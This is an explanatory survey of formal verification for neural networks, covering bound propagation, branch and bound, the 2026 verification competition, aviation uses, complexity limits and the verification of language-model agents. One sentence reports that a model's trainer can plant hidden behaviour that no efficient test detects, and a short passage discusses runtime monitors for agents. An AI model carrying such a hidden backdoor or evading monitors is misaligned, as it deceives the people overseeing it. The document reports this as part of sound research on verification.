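Linear programmes are slow to solve for large networks, and their solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics processors. *Efficient Neural Network Robustness Certification with General Activation Functions* (Zhang, Weng and colleagues, 2018) introduced CROWN, a method that replaces the solver with substitution. CROWN bounds each unstable ReLU from above by the upper side of the triangle and from below by the line αz, where the slope α can be any number from 0 to 1. It then works backwards from the output, replacing each unit with whichever line gives a valid bound, until the bound depends only on the input.

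In the example, y increases with p and decreases with q, so p gets its upper line and q its lower line:

y ≤ (z + 1)/2 − 2α(z − 0.5) = (0.5 − 2α)z + 0.5 + α.

This is a linear function of z, so its largest value is at z = −1 or z = 1. CROWN picks α by a fixed rule that minimises the area between the lower line and the ReLU. The rule gives α = 1 if |u| ≥ |l|, and α = 0 otherwise. For q the limits are −1.5 and 0.5, so α = 0 and the bound is 0.5z + 0.5, which reaches 1 and is no better than the bound from intervals.

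In *Fast and Complete*, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020) adjust the slopes with the kind of gradient method used to train networks. At α = 0.25 the two terms in z cancel and the bound is 0.75, as good as the linear programme's. In general, the best slopes give a bound as good as the linear programme's when both methods start from the same limits on each unit. The gradient method can also tighten those limits as it adjusts the slopes, so it can produce a better bound than the linear programme. Every α from 0 to 1 gives a valid bound, so a poor search only makes the bound looser.

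For a network with m layers of n units each, CROWN's running time grows as m²n³. Doubling the width multiplies the work by eight, and doubling the depth multiplies it by four. In 2018, CROWN could compute a bound for a network of more than 10,000 units in about a minute on a single processor core.

### Branch and bound on graphics processors

Bound propagation consists mostly of matrix multiplications, so a graphics processor can compute bounds for many cases at once. That makes it attractive for branch and bound, but plain CROWN cannot make full use of the conditions that a split imposes.

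The impossible fourth combination in the example, with p inactive and q active, can block the proof even though no input produces it. Substituting 0 for p and z − 0.5 for q gives y = 1 − 2z. If the verifier still lets z range from −1 to 1, its upper bound on y is 3, and it cannot finish the proof because it has no units left to split. Here the verifier could simply narrow the range of z, because z is the network's input. A condition on a unit deep inside a network does not translate so easily into a range of inputs. Xu and colleagues dealt with such cases by calling a linear-programming solver when necessary.

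Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Beta-CROWN*, found a way to include the conditions in the bound itself. In the fourth combination the conditions are −z ≥ 0 and z − 0.5 ≥ 0. Adding non-negative multiples of these quantities to y cannot lower it on any input that meets the conditions, so

y ≤ 1 − 2z + β₁(−z) + β₂(z − 0.5)

for any β₁ and β₂ that are zero or more. With β₁ = 0 and β₂ = 2, everything cancels and the bound is 0. With β₁ = 10 and β₂ = 12 it is −5. Larger multipliers lower the bound without limit, which can happen only if no input meets both conditions. The verifier can then discard the case. Wang and colleagues proved that branch and bound with this method is sound and complete for ReLU networks.

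The tests used networks that classify images from CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. On one network, an older verifier that used linear programmes averaged 2,368 seconds and about 1,000 cases per property, and reached the one-hour limit on 36% of properties. The new method averaged 118 seconds and 208,000 cases, and reached the limit on 3%. It explored roughly 4,000 times as many cases per second.

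The choice of which unit to split also affects the number of cases. A simple strategy scores every unit by how much splitting it is likely to improve the bound, then picks the highest. A better strategy tries splitting each of the few highest-scoring units before choosing one. On the deepest of the three networks in the test, the second strategy reduced the average number of cases from 205 to 41.

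Branching can greatly increase how much a verifier proves. On one small digit classifier, CROWN alone proved robustness for 15.8% of the test images, while Wang and colleagues, with branching, proved it for 72.7%, at about seven seconds per image. An attack had already found counterexamples that limited the possible figure to 73.2%, so almost no images remained undecided. On a different network, with eight layers of 100 units, they proved robustness for 62%, but the limit from the attack was 82%, so about 20% of the images remained undecided. A complete verifier with a time limit therefore leaves some questions unanswered, as an incomplete one does, though a longer limit can resolve more of them.

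These methods are the core of α,β-CROWN, the verifier that won the 2026 competition. According to Ladner and colleagues, it also uses cutting planes, which are extra inequalities that tighten the relaxation, and mixed-integer programming for smaller networks. In 2025 its developers added a technique that discards the parts of a case where no violation is possible. They report that this more than halved the running time of stability proofs that use Lyapunov functions.

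All the methods in the following table are sound, leaving rounding error aside.

| Method | Upper bound on y in the example | Complete for ReLU networks? | Growth in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1 | No | In proportion to the number of weights |
| Triangle relaxation | 0.75 | No | Polynomial, but needs a solver |
| CROWN, fixed slopes | 1 | No | m²n³ |
| CROWN, optimised slopes | 0.75 | No | Polynomial, repeated for each step of the search |
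| Reluplex | Proves y ≤ 0.6 without computing a bound on y | Yes | Exponential in the number of ReLUs at worst |
| Mixed-integer programming | 0.5 | Yes | Exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs at worst |
| Branch and bound with β-CROWN | 0.5 | Yes | Exponential in the number of unstable ReLUs at worst |

### Why softmax and attention are harder

The completeness proofs depend on a ReLU consisting of two straight pieces. Many networks use curved functions instead, such as the S-shaped tanh and sigmoid. CROWN can also enclose these between lines, using tangents and the line joining the curve's two ends. Zhang and colleagues found that this took only about 20% more computation than ReLU. But splitting a curve gives two shorter curves, so some error always remains. A verifier can still prove a property that holds by a comfortable margin, but it may never finish if the margin is zero.

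The transformers behind language models add two further operations as part of *attention*, which combines information from different tokens. A transformer computes lists of numbers from each token and multiplies the lists for two tokens together to get a score for the pair. Softmax then turns each token's scores into weights that add up to 1. The transformer uses these weights to average other numbers computed from the tokens, called values.

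Multiplication is difficult because both factors vary with the input. Suppose u and v each lie between −1 and 1. When both are 0, their product is 0, but the tightest linear inequalities valid over the whole range allow any value from −1 to 1 there. Splitting the range of u in half only halves the largest error, whereas splitting a ReLU removes its error.

Softmax is hard to bound because every weight depends on every score. With two scores s₁ and s₂, the first weight is e^(s₁)/(e^(s₁) + e^(s₂)). If both scores lie between −1 and 1, bounding the top and bottom of this fraction separately gives a range of 0.07 to 3.69, although a weight can never exceed 1. Rewriting the formula as 1/(1 + e^(s₂ − s₁)) gives the correct range, 0.12 to 0.88.

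Even correct ranges for the individual weights can produce a poor bound on the result. If both tokens have the value 10, their weighted average is 10 whatever the weights are. But a verifier that treats the two weights as independent, although they must add up to 1, gets a range of about 2.4 to 17.6. For a tighter bound, it would also have to track how the scores are related, since they all depend on the same text. The number of scores grows with the square of the text's length, and errors from one layer carry over into the next.

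Current verifiers can still handle these operations to some extent. The software library behind α,β-CROWN computes bounds for transformers, and α,β-CROWN can branch on curved functions as well as ReLUs. PyRAT supports softmax, but Kaulen and colleagues list it as complete only for ReLU-based networks.

### Training a network so that it can be verified

How hard a property is to prove depends on the weights, even when the function is the same. For every z between −1 and 1, the following network gives the same output as the example:

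y = ReLU(0.5 − ReLU(z − 0.5) − ReLU(0.5 − z)).

The two inner ReLUs never output a negative number, so the input to the outer one is at most 0.5. Interval arithmetic therefore proves y ≤ 0.5 without any splitting.

Certified training aims to produce weights with this advantage. Ordinary training reduces a network's error on the training examples, while robust training reduces the worst error that any permitted change to an example could cause. Computing that worst error exactly would mean solving a verification problem at every step, so developers estimate it. Adversarial training uses an attack to find an estimate, which is too low if a stronger attack exists. The estimate in certified training is a verifier's upper bound, which is never too low. Lowering this bound lowers the guaranteed limit on the worst error and favours weights for which the bound is tight. Tjeng and colleagues' digit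 classifier, which took 3.5 seconds per image to verify, was trained this way, and their solver did not have to explore any cases for at least half of the images.

Training can also lower the bound by making the network less accurate. Suppose it changes the output of the original example to y = 0.6p − 1.2q. The interval bound falls from 1 to 0.6, which proves the property. But the actual output at z = 0.5 also falls, from 0.5 to 0.3, so the network is now wrong if 0.5 was the right answer.

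Training for provable robustness greatly reduces accuracy on CIFAR-10. Ordinary training produces networks that label about 95% of the test images correctly. By 2024, the best networks trained for provable robustness to changes of up to 8 steps on the 255-step brightness scale labelled only a little over half correctly, and their labels were both correct and provably robust for about 40% of the images.

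## Which networks have been verified so far

Researchers have proved properties of hundreds of networks, the largest with 138 million parameters. In almost every case, the network takes only a few numbers as input, or the property covers only small changes to one particular input. Most of the evidence comes from VNN-COMP, an annual competition whose organisers run every verifier on the same problems.

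### The 2026 competition

An *instance* in the competition is one property of one network, with a time limit. Ladner and colleagues report that the 2026 regular track had 3,373 instances from 24 benchmarks, and that an extended track for less popular benchmarks had another 245. The researchers who propose a benchmark set its time limits, which normally total at most six hours. ACAS Xu instances got 116 seconds each, while those for VGG-16, a large image classifier, got 20 minutes on average. So "unresolved" means that a tool could not settle the instance within seconds or minutes on a single rented machine.

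A tool earns 10 points for a correct answer, whether a proof or a counterexample, loses 150 for a wrong one, and gets zero if it runs out of time. The organisers then rescale the points so that the best tool on each benchmark gets 100. They usually don't know the right answer in advance. If one tool claims a proof and another a counterexample, they run the network on the counterexample to check whether it is real. A false proof is therefore penalised only if another tool finds a counterexample.

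Eleven teams entered 13 tools. The table shows the top four in the regular track and SuperSimple, a deliberately simple tool that came ninth.

| Tool | Score (of 2,400) | Properties proved | Counterexamples found | Wrong answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 2344.0 | 1,982 | 1,182 | 1 |
| Vibecheck | 2278.6 | 1,947 | 1,161 | 0 |
| PyRAT | 1813.6 | 1,586 | 1,093 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 1725.5 | 1,639 | 998 | 94 |
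| SuperSimple | 665.3 | 544 | 1,007 | 14 |

α,β-CROWN also won in 2025, when seven tools competed on 16 regular benchmarks. Vibecheck is new. Two researchers at Stony Brook University built it in two months with Claude Code, a programming tool based on Anthropic's language models. NeuralSAT would have come third if it had left its 94 wrong answers blank.

SuperSimple runs an attack to look for counterexamples, then tries a proof by bound propagation without splitting. It still solved 46% of the instances, mostly by finding counterexamples. Its author, Konstantin Kaulen, entered it partly to show which benchmarks have become too easy. On a malware detection benchmark, it solved 149 of 150 instances, one fewer than the winner.

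The counts of "proved" properties for some lower-ranked tools include results that are not proofs. NNV and its successor n2v can fall back on a statistical method that gives only a probabilistic guarantee. SobolBox samples the network's outputs and reports a property as true if the observed range contains no violation, a method its developer acknowledges is unsound.

### What the winner proved

α,β-CROWN solved 94% of the regular track, but more than a third of its answers were counterexamples. Its results on some of the benchmarks were as follows.

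| Benchmark | Parameters | Inputs | Proved | Violated | Unresolved |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quadrotor stability | 275 | 6 | 68 | 12 | 0 |
| Sentence classifiers (safeNLP) | 4,000 | 30 | 418 | 662 | 0 |
| ACAS Xu | 13,000 | 5 | 139 | 47 | 0 |
| Vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | 3,072 | 123 | 0 | 77 |
| Engine life (Collins) | 60,000–262,000 | 400–800 | 45 | 17 | 0 |
| Small image classifiers (CORA) | 575,000–1.1 million | 784 or 3,072 | 25 | 127 | 28 |
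| Traffic signs | 0.9–1.8 million | 2,700–12,000 | 0 | 36 | 9 |
| CIFAR-100 | 2.5–3.8 million | 3,072 | 127 | 33 | 40 |
| TinyImageNet | 3.6 million | 9,408 | 139 | 38 | 23 |
| VGG-16 | 138 million | 150,528 | 18 | 0 | 0 |

The sentence classifiers account for almost a third of all instances in the track, so the overall percentage depends heavily on one small type of network.

Verification tools have improved on the ACAS Xu networks since 2017. That year, Reluplex averaged 11 minutes per network on the property about head-on intruders and timed out on some of the other properties. Three tools have now settled all 186 instances within the time limit, and PyRAT took less than three seconds on each of the first 45.

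Progress since 2025 is harder to measure. The next table compares the number of instances α,β-CROWN proved, found violated and left unresolved with the numbers Kaulen and colleagues reported for the previous year.

| Benchmark | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | 139 / 47 / 0 | 139 / 47 / 0 |
| safeNLP | 433 / 647 / 0 | 418 / 662 / 0 |
| CORA | 22 / 131 / 27 | 25 / 127 / 28 |
| CIFAR-100 | 100 / 29 / 71 | 127 / 33 / 40 |
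| Engine life | 39 / 23 / 0 | 45 / 17 / 0 |

Only CIFAR-100 shows a clear improvement, and some of it may be luck, because many benchmarks draw their inputs at random and the images probably changed between the two years. NeuralSAT solved 112 CIFAR-100 instances in the first year and 137 in the second, although both reports list the same version of its code. α,β-CROWN solved every engine-life instance in both years, so the change in those figures also comes from a new draw.

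### Why parameter counts mislead

α,β-CROWN proved every property of VGG-16 but left more than a third of the vision transformer instances unresolved, even though the transformers have about 1,800 times fewer parameters. How much a network's behaviour can vary over the inputs that the property allows is a better guide to difficulty than parameter count. For a ReLU network, that variation depends largely on how many units can switch between active and inactive.

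The VGG-16 properties range from changes to a single pixel, which leave most of the network's units in the same state, to changes to all 150,528 input values. Ladner and colleagues do not say how large the changes to all the inputs are. Verifying these properties is impressive engineering, because the verifier has to propagate bounds through a network with 138 million parameters, but there are only 18 instances, and they show robustness only around a few photographs.

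The networks in another benchmark have up to 67 million parameters but only two inputs. Many of the parameters are zero because the proposer rearranged a branching design into ordinary layers that most tools can read. α,β-CROWN settled all 32 instances, each of which covers every input pair with both values between −2 and 2.

It is also possible to prove more useful properties of networks with few inputs. In the quadrotor benchmark, tools check whether a Lyapunov function falls at every step, for all states in a ring around the target. α,β-CROWN and Vibecheck settled all 80 instances, and no other tool proved any. These proofs cover whole regions of states, whereas a robustness proof covers only inputs close to one image. But the benchmark replaces the equations of motion with a small ReLU network trained to approximate them, so the proofs apply to a real quadrotor only as far as that approximation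 does.

### How benchmark selection affects the results

The proportion of benchmark instances proved does not measure the proportion of inputs on which a network is robust, because some benchmarks filter their images. The CIFAR-100 and TinyImageNet benchmarks exclude images that plain CROWN could already verify, which makes the results look worse than they would on ordinary images. The vision-transformer benchmark excludes both images that were easy to verify and images for which an attack had found a counterexample.

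Kaulen's new benchmark for 2026 provides a fairer measure, because he first ran α,β-CROWN on all 10,000 test images for each of six networks, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. Developers had trained all six for provable robustness. The results for four of them were:

| Images and permitted change | Correct labels | Correct and provably robust | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 83.54% | 66.04% | 6.58% |
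| CIFAR-10, 2/255, wider network | 85.37% | 60.28% | 14.33% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 57.19% | 35.49% | 1.34% |
| TinyImageNet, 1/255 | 41.21% | 27.81% | 2.36% |

Widening the first network made it more accurate, but the verifier proved robustness for fewer images. It also ran out of time on more than twice as many images as before, so the drop may partly reflect the verifier's limits rather than a less robust network. For the competition, Kaulen picked 60 instances and deliberately included many hard ones. α,β-CROWN proved 27, found violations in 11 and left 22 unresolved.

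Networks trained without any such aim can do much worse. The traffic-sign benchmark uses networks whose weights are mostly limited to +1 and −1 so that they can run on cheap hardware. It has 45 instances, with three images for each combination of three networks and five sizes of change. No tool proved any of the instances, and α,β-CROWN found counterexamples to 36, even though the best of the networks labels 96% of German test signs correctly.

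### Transformers and text

α,β-CROWN's developers built the vision transformers specifically for verification. One has two layers and the other three, with three attention heads per layer. The developers also replaced layer normalisation, a standard component that rescales values by dividing by a quantity computed from the input, with a simpler operation that is fixed after training. The networks label 59.78% and 62.21% of the unaltered CIFAR-10 images correctly. The property allows each pixel value to change by 1/255, the smallest step in an ordinary digital image. Even so, α,β-CROWN proved only 123 of the 200 instances.

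Another tool, ACT from the University of New South Wales, reported proofs for all 200. This result needs independent confirmation because the benchmark contains hardly any known counterexamples, so the competition had little chance of exposing a false proof. ACT also gave ten wrong answers on other benchmarks, and on CIFAR-100, which has simpler operations, it proved 35 instances, while α,β-CROWN proved 127. False proofs have been reported before. In 2025, NNV reported proofs for 190 of the 200 CIFAR-100 instances, although α,β-CROWN had found counterexamples to 29 of the 200.

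None of the benchmarks Ladner and colleagues describe has a network that generates text. The closest is safeNLP, which has two classifiers that sort sentences. One recognises when a user is asking whether they are talking to a machine, and the other deals with medical queries. The benchmark's proposers make variants of a sentence by altering characters and words and by having a language model paraphrase it. A second language model, Sentence-BERT, turns each variant into a list of numbers. The proposers then take the smallest 30-dimensional box that contains all the variants, and the verifier tries to prove that the classifier gives every point in the box the same label.

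α,β-CROWN proved this for 418 of 1,080 boxes and found a violation in the other 662. Sentence-BERT lies outside the proof, which covers only the classifier's 4,000 or so parameters. A new paraphrase may fall outside the box, where the proof says nothing about it. Conversely, a point that violates the property may not correspond to any sentence.

Some proofs cover the transformer itself. *Fast and Precise Certification of Transformers* (Bonaert, Dimitrov and colleagues, 2021) proved that some sentiment classifiers give a text the same label no matter which of its words are replaced by listed synonyms. The number of combinations grows exponentially with the length of the text, so testing them all soon becomes impossible. But a sentiment classifier outputs only one label, and these transformers were far smaller than the models behind chatbots. NeuralSAT's developers are working towards verifying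 text generators. Their 2026 preprint *ZonoGPT* is about bounding the values inside large GPT models, the family of transformers that includes ChatGPT's models.

### Proofs of accuracy

Robustness proofs do not show that a network's answers are right. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), Gross, Agrawal and colleagues set out to prove how often a transformer is right across all possible inputs. They trained one-layer transformers to output the largest of a few numbers. Four numbers between 0 and 63 give about 16.8 million possible inputs, so a computer can prove the exact accuracy by trying them all.

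Gross and colleagues then looked for shorter proofs based on how the network works. The network puts the most attention on the largest number and copies it to the output. A proof can therefore bound how strongly attention favours larger numbers, and how reliably the copying works, without running the network on every sequence. They tried 102 proof strategies on 151 trained networks, and the shorter proofs tended to guarantee a lower accuracy. One reason is that the weights contain small irregularities that the explanation does not account for. A proof must allow for the worst case of each irregularity, and these worst cases add up.

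In *Towards a Unified and Verified Understanding of Group-Operation Networks* (2024), Wu, Jaburi and colleagues applied the idea to one-hidden-layer networks that combine two permutations of five objects. They proved an accuracy of at least 95% for 45% of the networks they trained, in about a third of the time it would take to try all 14,400 inputs. Compact proofs are attractive because they might work where trying every input is impossible, but both studies used tasks small enough to check exhaustively.

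### Networks written from a specification

Proofs are much easier when the weights are chosen deliberately rather than learned from data. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) studied networks built by a language model, which takes a plain-language specification and writes a short Python program that sets every weight without training data. They examined 15 such networks, none of them transformers, and proved that 12 give exactly the right answer on every input in a stated domain.

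| Task | Parameters | Domain | Time for the proof |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 177 | Graphs of any size with edge lengths from 1 to 5, for distances up to 4,096 | 2 s |
| Routing internet addresses | 1,320 | All 2³² addresses | 23 s |
| 8-bit arithmetic and logic | 8,840 | All 327,680 inputs | 4.5 s |
| Card-number checksum | 31,298 | All 10¹⁶ strings of 16 digits | 0.1 s |
| Checking a completed Sudoku | 177,878 | All 9⁸¹ filled grids | under 1 s |
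| Detecting check in chess | 194,618 | Boards with one white king, not next to the black king | 63 s |

The proof for the arithmetic network consists of running all 327,680 inputs. The checksum network has 10¹⁶ possible input strings, which is too many to run. But the checksum adds up 16 values, each between 0 and 9, so the total must be one of 145 numbers, and the proof covers those 145 cases instead. Most of the networks have weights that are small integers or short binary fractions, which lets Bhattacharjee and colleagues prove that the computer's arithmetic introduces no rounding error.

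The proofs also predict where a network will fail. The shortest-path network cannot represent a distance above 4,096. On a chain of edges that each have length 5, it should therefore first fail at the 820th edge, where the distance reaches 4,100, and it first failed there, as predicted.

The language model made a mistake on one of the 12, the day-of-week network, where it wrote a constant as 4 instead of 5. This made every date wrong by a day, and the proof applies to the corrected version. To test the method on new tasks, Bhattacharjee and colleagues generated 30 specifications with random details and gave each to a fresh session of Claude Opus 5.5. They proved that 25 of the first attempts were exact. The other five compute tax, and each was within 11 cents of the right amount when tested at every whole dollar.

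These are among the strongest correctness results for any neural network, but they concern tasks that ordinary software already handles. Bhattacharjee and colleagues acknowledge that a program would be simpler for a rule on its own, but they see a use for written networks on devices that can run only networks, or in larger models that combine learned and exact parts. For a task such as recognising stop signs, the language model would have no complete specification to work from.

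### Aircraft

Aviation has clearer reasons than most industries to pay for proofs, because manufacturers need approval for safety-critical software. Collins Aerospace, which makes aircraft equipment, contributed a benchmark of three networks that use measurements from several sensors over time to predict how much longer a component such as a bearing, pump or engine will last. Airlines could use the estimate to schedule repairs, and pilots could see it during a flight.

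The benchmark has three kinds of property. Robustness properties require the prediction to stay within limits when between 2 and 16 of the inputs vary by 5% to 40%. Monotonicity properties require the prediction to move in the expected direction when inputs shift in a given direction by 5% to 20%. Both apply only around particular points from the test data. The third kind requires the prediction to lie in an expected range whenever the inputs lie in certain ranges.

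Seven tools settled all 62 instances in 2026, proving 45 and finding counterexamples to 17, so verification is already practical for a network like this. The counterexamples are also useful to engineers, though someone has to decide whether each one reveals a fault in the network or a property that is too strict, as happened with ACAS Xu.

A second Collins benchmark uses a network with 1.8 million parameters and 1.2 million inputs, and all six of its properties were false. Another aviation benchmark tests a controller that steers an aircraft along a taxiway using a camera. It reuses a combined network from *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models*, in which Sydney Katz, Anthony Corso and colleagues (2021) joined a second network, the generator, to the front of the controller. The generator produces the camera image from four numbers: the aircraft's sideways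 position, its heading error and two that represent changes in the surroundings. A property can then restrict those four numbers instead of the pixels. Nine tools settled all 60 instances, of which 59 were true. The proofs cover every image the generator can produce within the chosen ranges, but a real camera may produce others.

Regulators do not yet require such proofs. The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) worked with Collins on a 2023 report, *Formal Methods use for Learning Assurance*, about using verification to support approval. In its 2024 guidance on machine learning, EASA asks applicants to show that a trained model is stable and robust in its intended conditions, and includes formal methods as one way to do so. In November 2025 the agency opened a consultation on its first proposed rules for trustworthy AI in aviation.

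The industry bodies EUROCAE and SAE International have been drafting a companion standard, ED-324/ARP6983, for developing aircraft systems that contain machine learning. The draft covers only models that finish training before they enter service. Their weights stay fixed in use, so further learning cannot invalidate a proof about those weights.

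## What theory rules out

A verifier may run out of time on a network because the verifier is slow. But computer scientists have also proved limits on what every possible verifier can do. These theorems depend on assumptions about the network, its inputs or the verifier, so they are easy to misapply to cases where those assumptions do not hold.

### NP-completeness

NP is the class of yes-or-no problems in which every "yes" has a short certificate that a computer can check quickly. If the question is whether a Sudoku has a solution, the certificate is the completed grid. A problem is NP-complete if it belongs to NP and a computer can quickly translate every other NP problem into it. A fast method for one NP-complete problem would therefore solve every NP problem quickly, and most computer scientists believe no such method exists.

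Katz and colleagues published a proof in 2017 that deciding whether a counterexample exists is NP-complete for ReLU networks. The problem is to decide whether any input satisfies a given list of linear inequalities on the network's inputs and outputs. The list of which ReLUs are active is a suitable certificate, because a linear programme can then quickly find the input.

To show that the problem is hard, the proof translates a standard NP-complete puzzle, 3-SAT, into a network. A 3-SAT puzzle is a list of clauses, each of which joins three statements with "or". The question is whether some choice of true and false makes every clause true. Bollig gives this example:

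(X₁ or X₂ or X₃) and (not X₁ or X₂ or not X₃) and (not X₂ or X₃ or X₄).

Write 1 for true and 0 for false, so that "not X" becomes 1 − x. Each clause then needs one ReLU:

c₁ = 1 − ReLU(1 − x₁ − x₂ − x₃)

c₂ = 1 − ReLU(x₁ − x₂ + x₃ − 1)

c₃ = 1 − ReLU(x₂ − x₃ − x₄)

If x₁, x₂ and x₃ are all 0, the first ReLU outputs 1 and c₁ is 0. If any of them is 1, the ReLU outputs 0 and c₁ is 1. The other two clauses work the same way, so y = c₁ + c₂ + c₃ equals 3 exactly when every clause is true.

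There is a loophole, because a network's inputs can be fractions. Setting every x to 0.5 gives y = 3 whatever the clauses are. The network therefore needs an extra output for each input:

zᵢ = ReLU(xᵢ − 0.5) + ReLU(0.5 − xᵢ) − 0.5.

zᵢ is zero only when xᵢ is 0 or 1. The puzzle has a solution exactly when some input gives y = 3 and makes every zᵢ zero. The network has 11 ReLUs, and this number grows in proportion to the length of the puzzle. A verifier that was fast on every ReLU network would therefore be fast on every 3-SAT puzzle.

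*Reachability in Simple Neural Networks* (Sälzer and Lange, 2022) repaired flaws in the original proof. For example, Katz and colleagues tried to exclude values of x such as 0.5 by requiring ReLU(ε − x) + ReLU(x − 1 + ε) to be at most ε, for some small ε. But x = 0.5 makes both terms zero, so it meets the requirement. Sälzer and Lange also showed that the problem remains hard for networks with one hidden layer and one output. It also remains hard when the weights and biases can take only three values: one negative, one positive and zero.

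To prove a property, a verifier must show that no counterexample exists. Bollig classifies this problem as coNP-complete, which means it is as hard as showing that a 3-SAT puzzle has no solution. A counterexample is a short disproof of a false property, but computer scientists do not expect every true property to have a short proof. A branch-and-bound proof, for example, can be as long as its list of cases.

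The theorem is about how one method performs across all networks, including those built to encode a difficult puzzle, so it doesn't show that any particular network is hard to verify. In the example above, every input feeds two ReLUs that switch in the middle of its range, but in a trained network many units are stable, and splitting a few of the others often fixes the state of the rest. This is why Reluplex needed so few splits on the ACAS Xu networks. If a network has no ReLUs, the problem is an easy linear programme. Katz and colleagues point out that solvers for logical puzzles face the same worst case and often do well in practice.

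If P ≠ NP, as most computer scientists believe, the theorem rules out any method that is fast on every ReLU network. A developer usually has to run the verifier to find out whether it will finish.

### Undecidability

An exponential method eventually finishes, but an undecidable problem has no method that always gives the right answer. Rice's theorem, which Henry Gordon Rice published in 1953, applies to any property of a program's behaviour, rather than its code, that some programs have and others lack. No algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has that property.

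No algorithm can decide, for every program, whether it ever prints "yes". For any program P, we can write a new program that runs P with its printing turned off and then prints "yes". The new program prints "yes" exactly when P stops, so an algorithm that could decide whether any program prints "yes" could also decide whether any program stops. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can decide this for every program.

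The argument assumes that programs may run forever and use unlimited memory, but a network that goes through its layers once does neither. If its inputs have a fixed length and precision, there are finitely many of them, and a computer could in principle try them all.

An algorithm can decide whether a ReLU network meets its specification, even when the inputs are exact real numbers. Bollig proves this by translating the network and the specification into a decidable logic of sums and inequalities. The specification may contain "for every" and "there exists", which VNN-LIB does not allow in its assertions. For networks that also use sigmoid, tanh and a logarithmic variant of ReLU, nobody knows whether such an algorithm exists. Bollig presents a proof that this question is equivalent to Tarski's exponential function problem, an open problem about arithmetic with exponentials. The question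 does not arise on real hardware, which stores each number in a fixed number of bits.

Verification questions can become undecidable once the input can have any length. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time, updating a stored state. Bollig shows that no algorithm can decide, for every such network, whether some string scores above one half. In *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability*, Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange (2024) studied transformer encoders, which read a whole text at once, and asked whether a given encoder accepts at least one input. This question is undecidable for the idealised encoders that theorists usually study. It becomes decidable when every number has a fixed number of bits, but in some settings it is still NEXPTIME-hard. Computer scientists have proved that NEXPTIME-hard problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, whereas they only believe this about NP-complete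 problems.

A language model with a limited context window avoids undecidability, but an agent built around it may not. *The Token Not Taken* (Hydari and Iqbal, 2026) describes an agent as a loop. The agent's state includes the user's goal, the conversation, stored memory, the available tools and its environment, such as files and databases. In each round, the model reads a text assembled from this state and writes an output. Ordinary software turns the output into an action, whose result updates the state. Each call to the model is a bounded computation, but the number of rounds and the size of the files may have no limit.

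Rice's theorem then applies again. Suppose an agent reliably follows instructions, and a user asks it to run a program P and send an email when P finishes. Anyone who could always predict whether the agent will send the email could also predict whether any given program finishes. The agent does not need a tool that runs code. Turing's model of a computer consists of a finite table of rules and an unlimited tape, so a network could store the table and a file could serve as the tape.

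A real disk is finite, so the agent's behaviour remains decidable in principle. But a one-terabyte disk can have 2^(8 × 10¹²) possible contents, too many to check. Limiting the number of rounds also makes the behaviour decidable, though there may still be far too many cases to check.

The same theorem applies to conventional software. No algorithm can decide for every C program whether it will ever dereference a null pointer, yet the seL4 team proved that their kernel never does. They only needed an answer for one program, they worked out the proof themselves, and they could change the code when they couldn't complete the proof. Automatic tools avoid the theorem by sometimes failing to give a useful answer. For example, GPUVerify reports data races in some programs that have none.

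A kernel, like an agent, may run indefinitely, so the seL4 proof uses invariants that hold however long the kernel runs. The same reasoning could work for an agent. If a runtime monitor blocks every email, the agent never sends one, no matter how many rounds it runs or what the model writes. Invariants about what the model will write are much harder to find because nobody designed the weights around them, a difficulty unrelated to Rice's theorem.

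### The number of possible prompts

Testing every input is feasible for some small networks but not for a language model. A vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows 50,000²⁰, or about 9.5 × 10⁹³, sequences of 20 tokens. Hydari and Iqbal calculate this figure for a model's possible continuations, and the number of possible 20-token prompts is the same. At a billion prompts a second, testing them all would take about 3 × 10⁷⁷ years.

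A huge number of inputs does not by itself prevent a proof. There are about 2 × 10⁷⁷ ways to fill in a Sudoku grid, and Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved in under a second that their network classifies all of them correctly. They relied on having the weights and knowing what each one was for, so a verifier that can only send prompts and read the answers can't use their method.

*From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (Agarwal, Faizi and colleagues, 2026) states that, in the worst case, a sound black-box verifier needs a number of queries at least proportional to the number of inputs the specification covers. The paper gives no proof, but the reason is simple. Suppose a verifier reports that a property is proved without having tried some input w. A second model could give the same answers everywhere except at w, where it violates the property. The verifier would get the same answers from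 this model and wrongly report that the property is proved. A sound verifier must therefore try every input before it reports a proof.

In 2022, cryptographers showed that, under standard assumptions, someone who trains a model can plant hidden behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

The lower bound assumes that the verifier has no information about the model beyond its answers, so it does not apply to bound propagation or branch and bound, which use the weights. It also does not rule out weaker claims, such as an estimate of how often a model fails on a certain kind of prompt.

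Agarwal and colleagues propose restricting D to a set with a compact description. For instance, a bank might accept only requests of the form "transfer [amount] to [account]", and a machine with a few states can recognise exactly those requests. If the language model were also available as a finite-state machine, a model checker could combine the two and examine all the permitted requests together.

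Agarwal and colleagues describe how to extract a weighted automaton from a one-layer transformer. A weighted automaton has a finite number of states and a numerical weight on every move between them. It scores a string by multiplying the weights along each path the string allows and adding the products.

They begin by rewriting attention as a step-by-step calculation. Attention computes a weighted average, which is one sum divided by another, so a recurrent network can update it as each token arrives. (As printed, their formulas divide by the second sum twice. Two tokens that each have the value 10 and a score of 0 would then average 5. Leaving out the final division corrects this.)

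Next they build a table with a row for every possible beginning of a string and a column for every possible ending, up to a chosen length θ. Each entry is the network's output for that beginning followed by that ending. If the rows are all combinations of a few basic rows, a small automaton can reproduce the outputs exactly, and a standard matrix method finds its weights. If the rows are only approximately such combinations, the automaton reproduces the outputs approximately, with an error that Agarwal and colleagues bound. A property of an approximate automaton carries over to the network only if it holds by a margin larger than this error.

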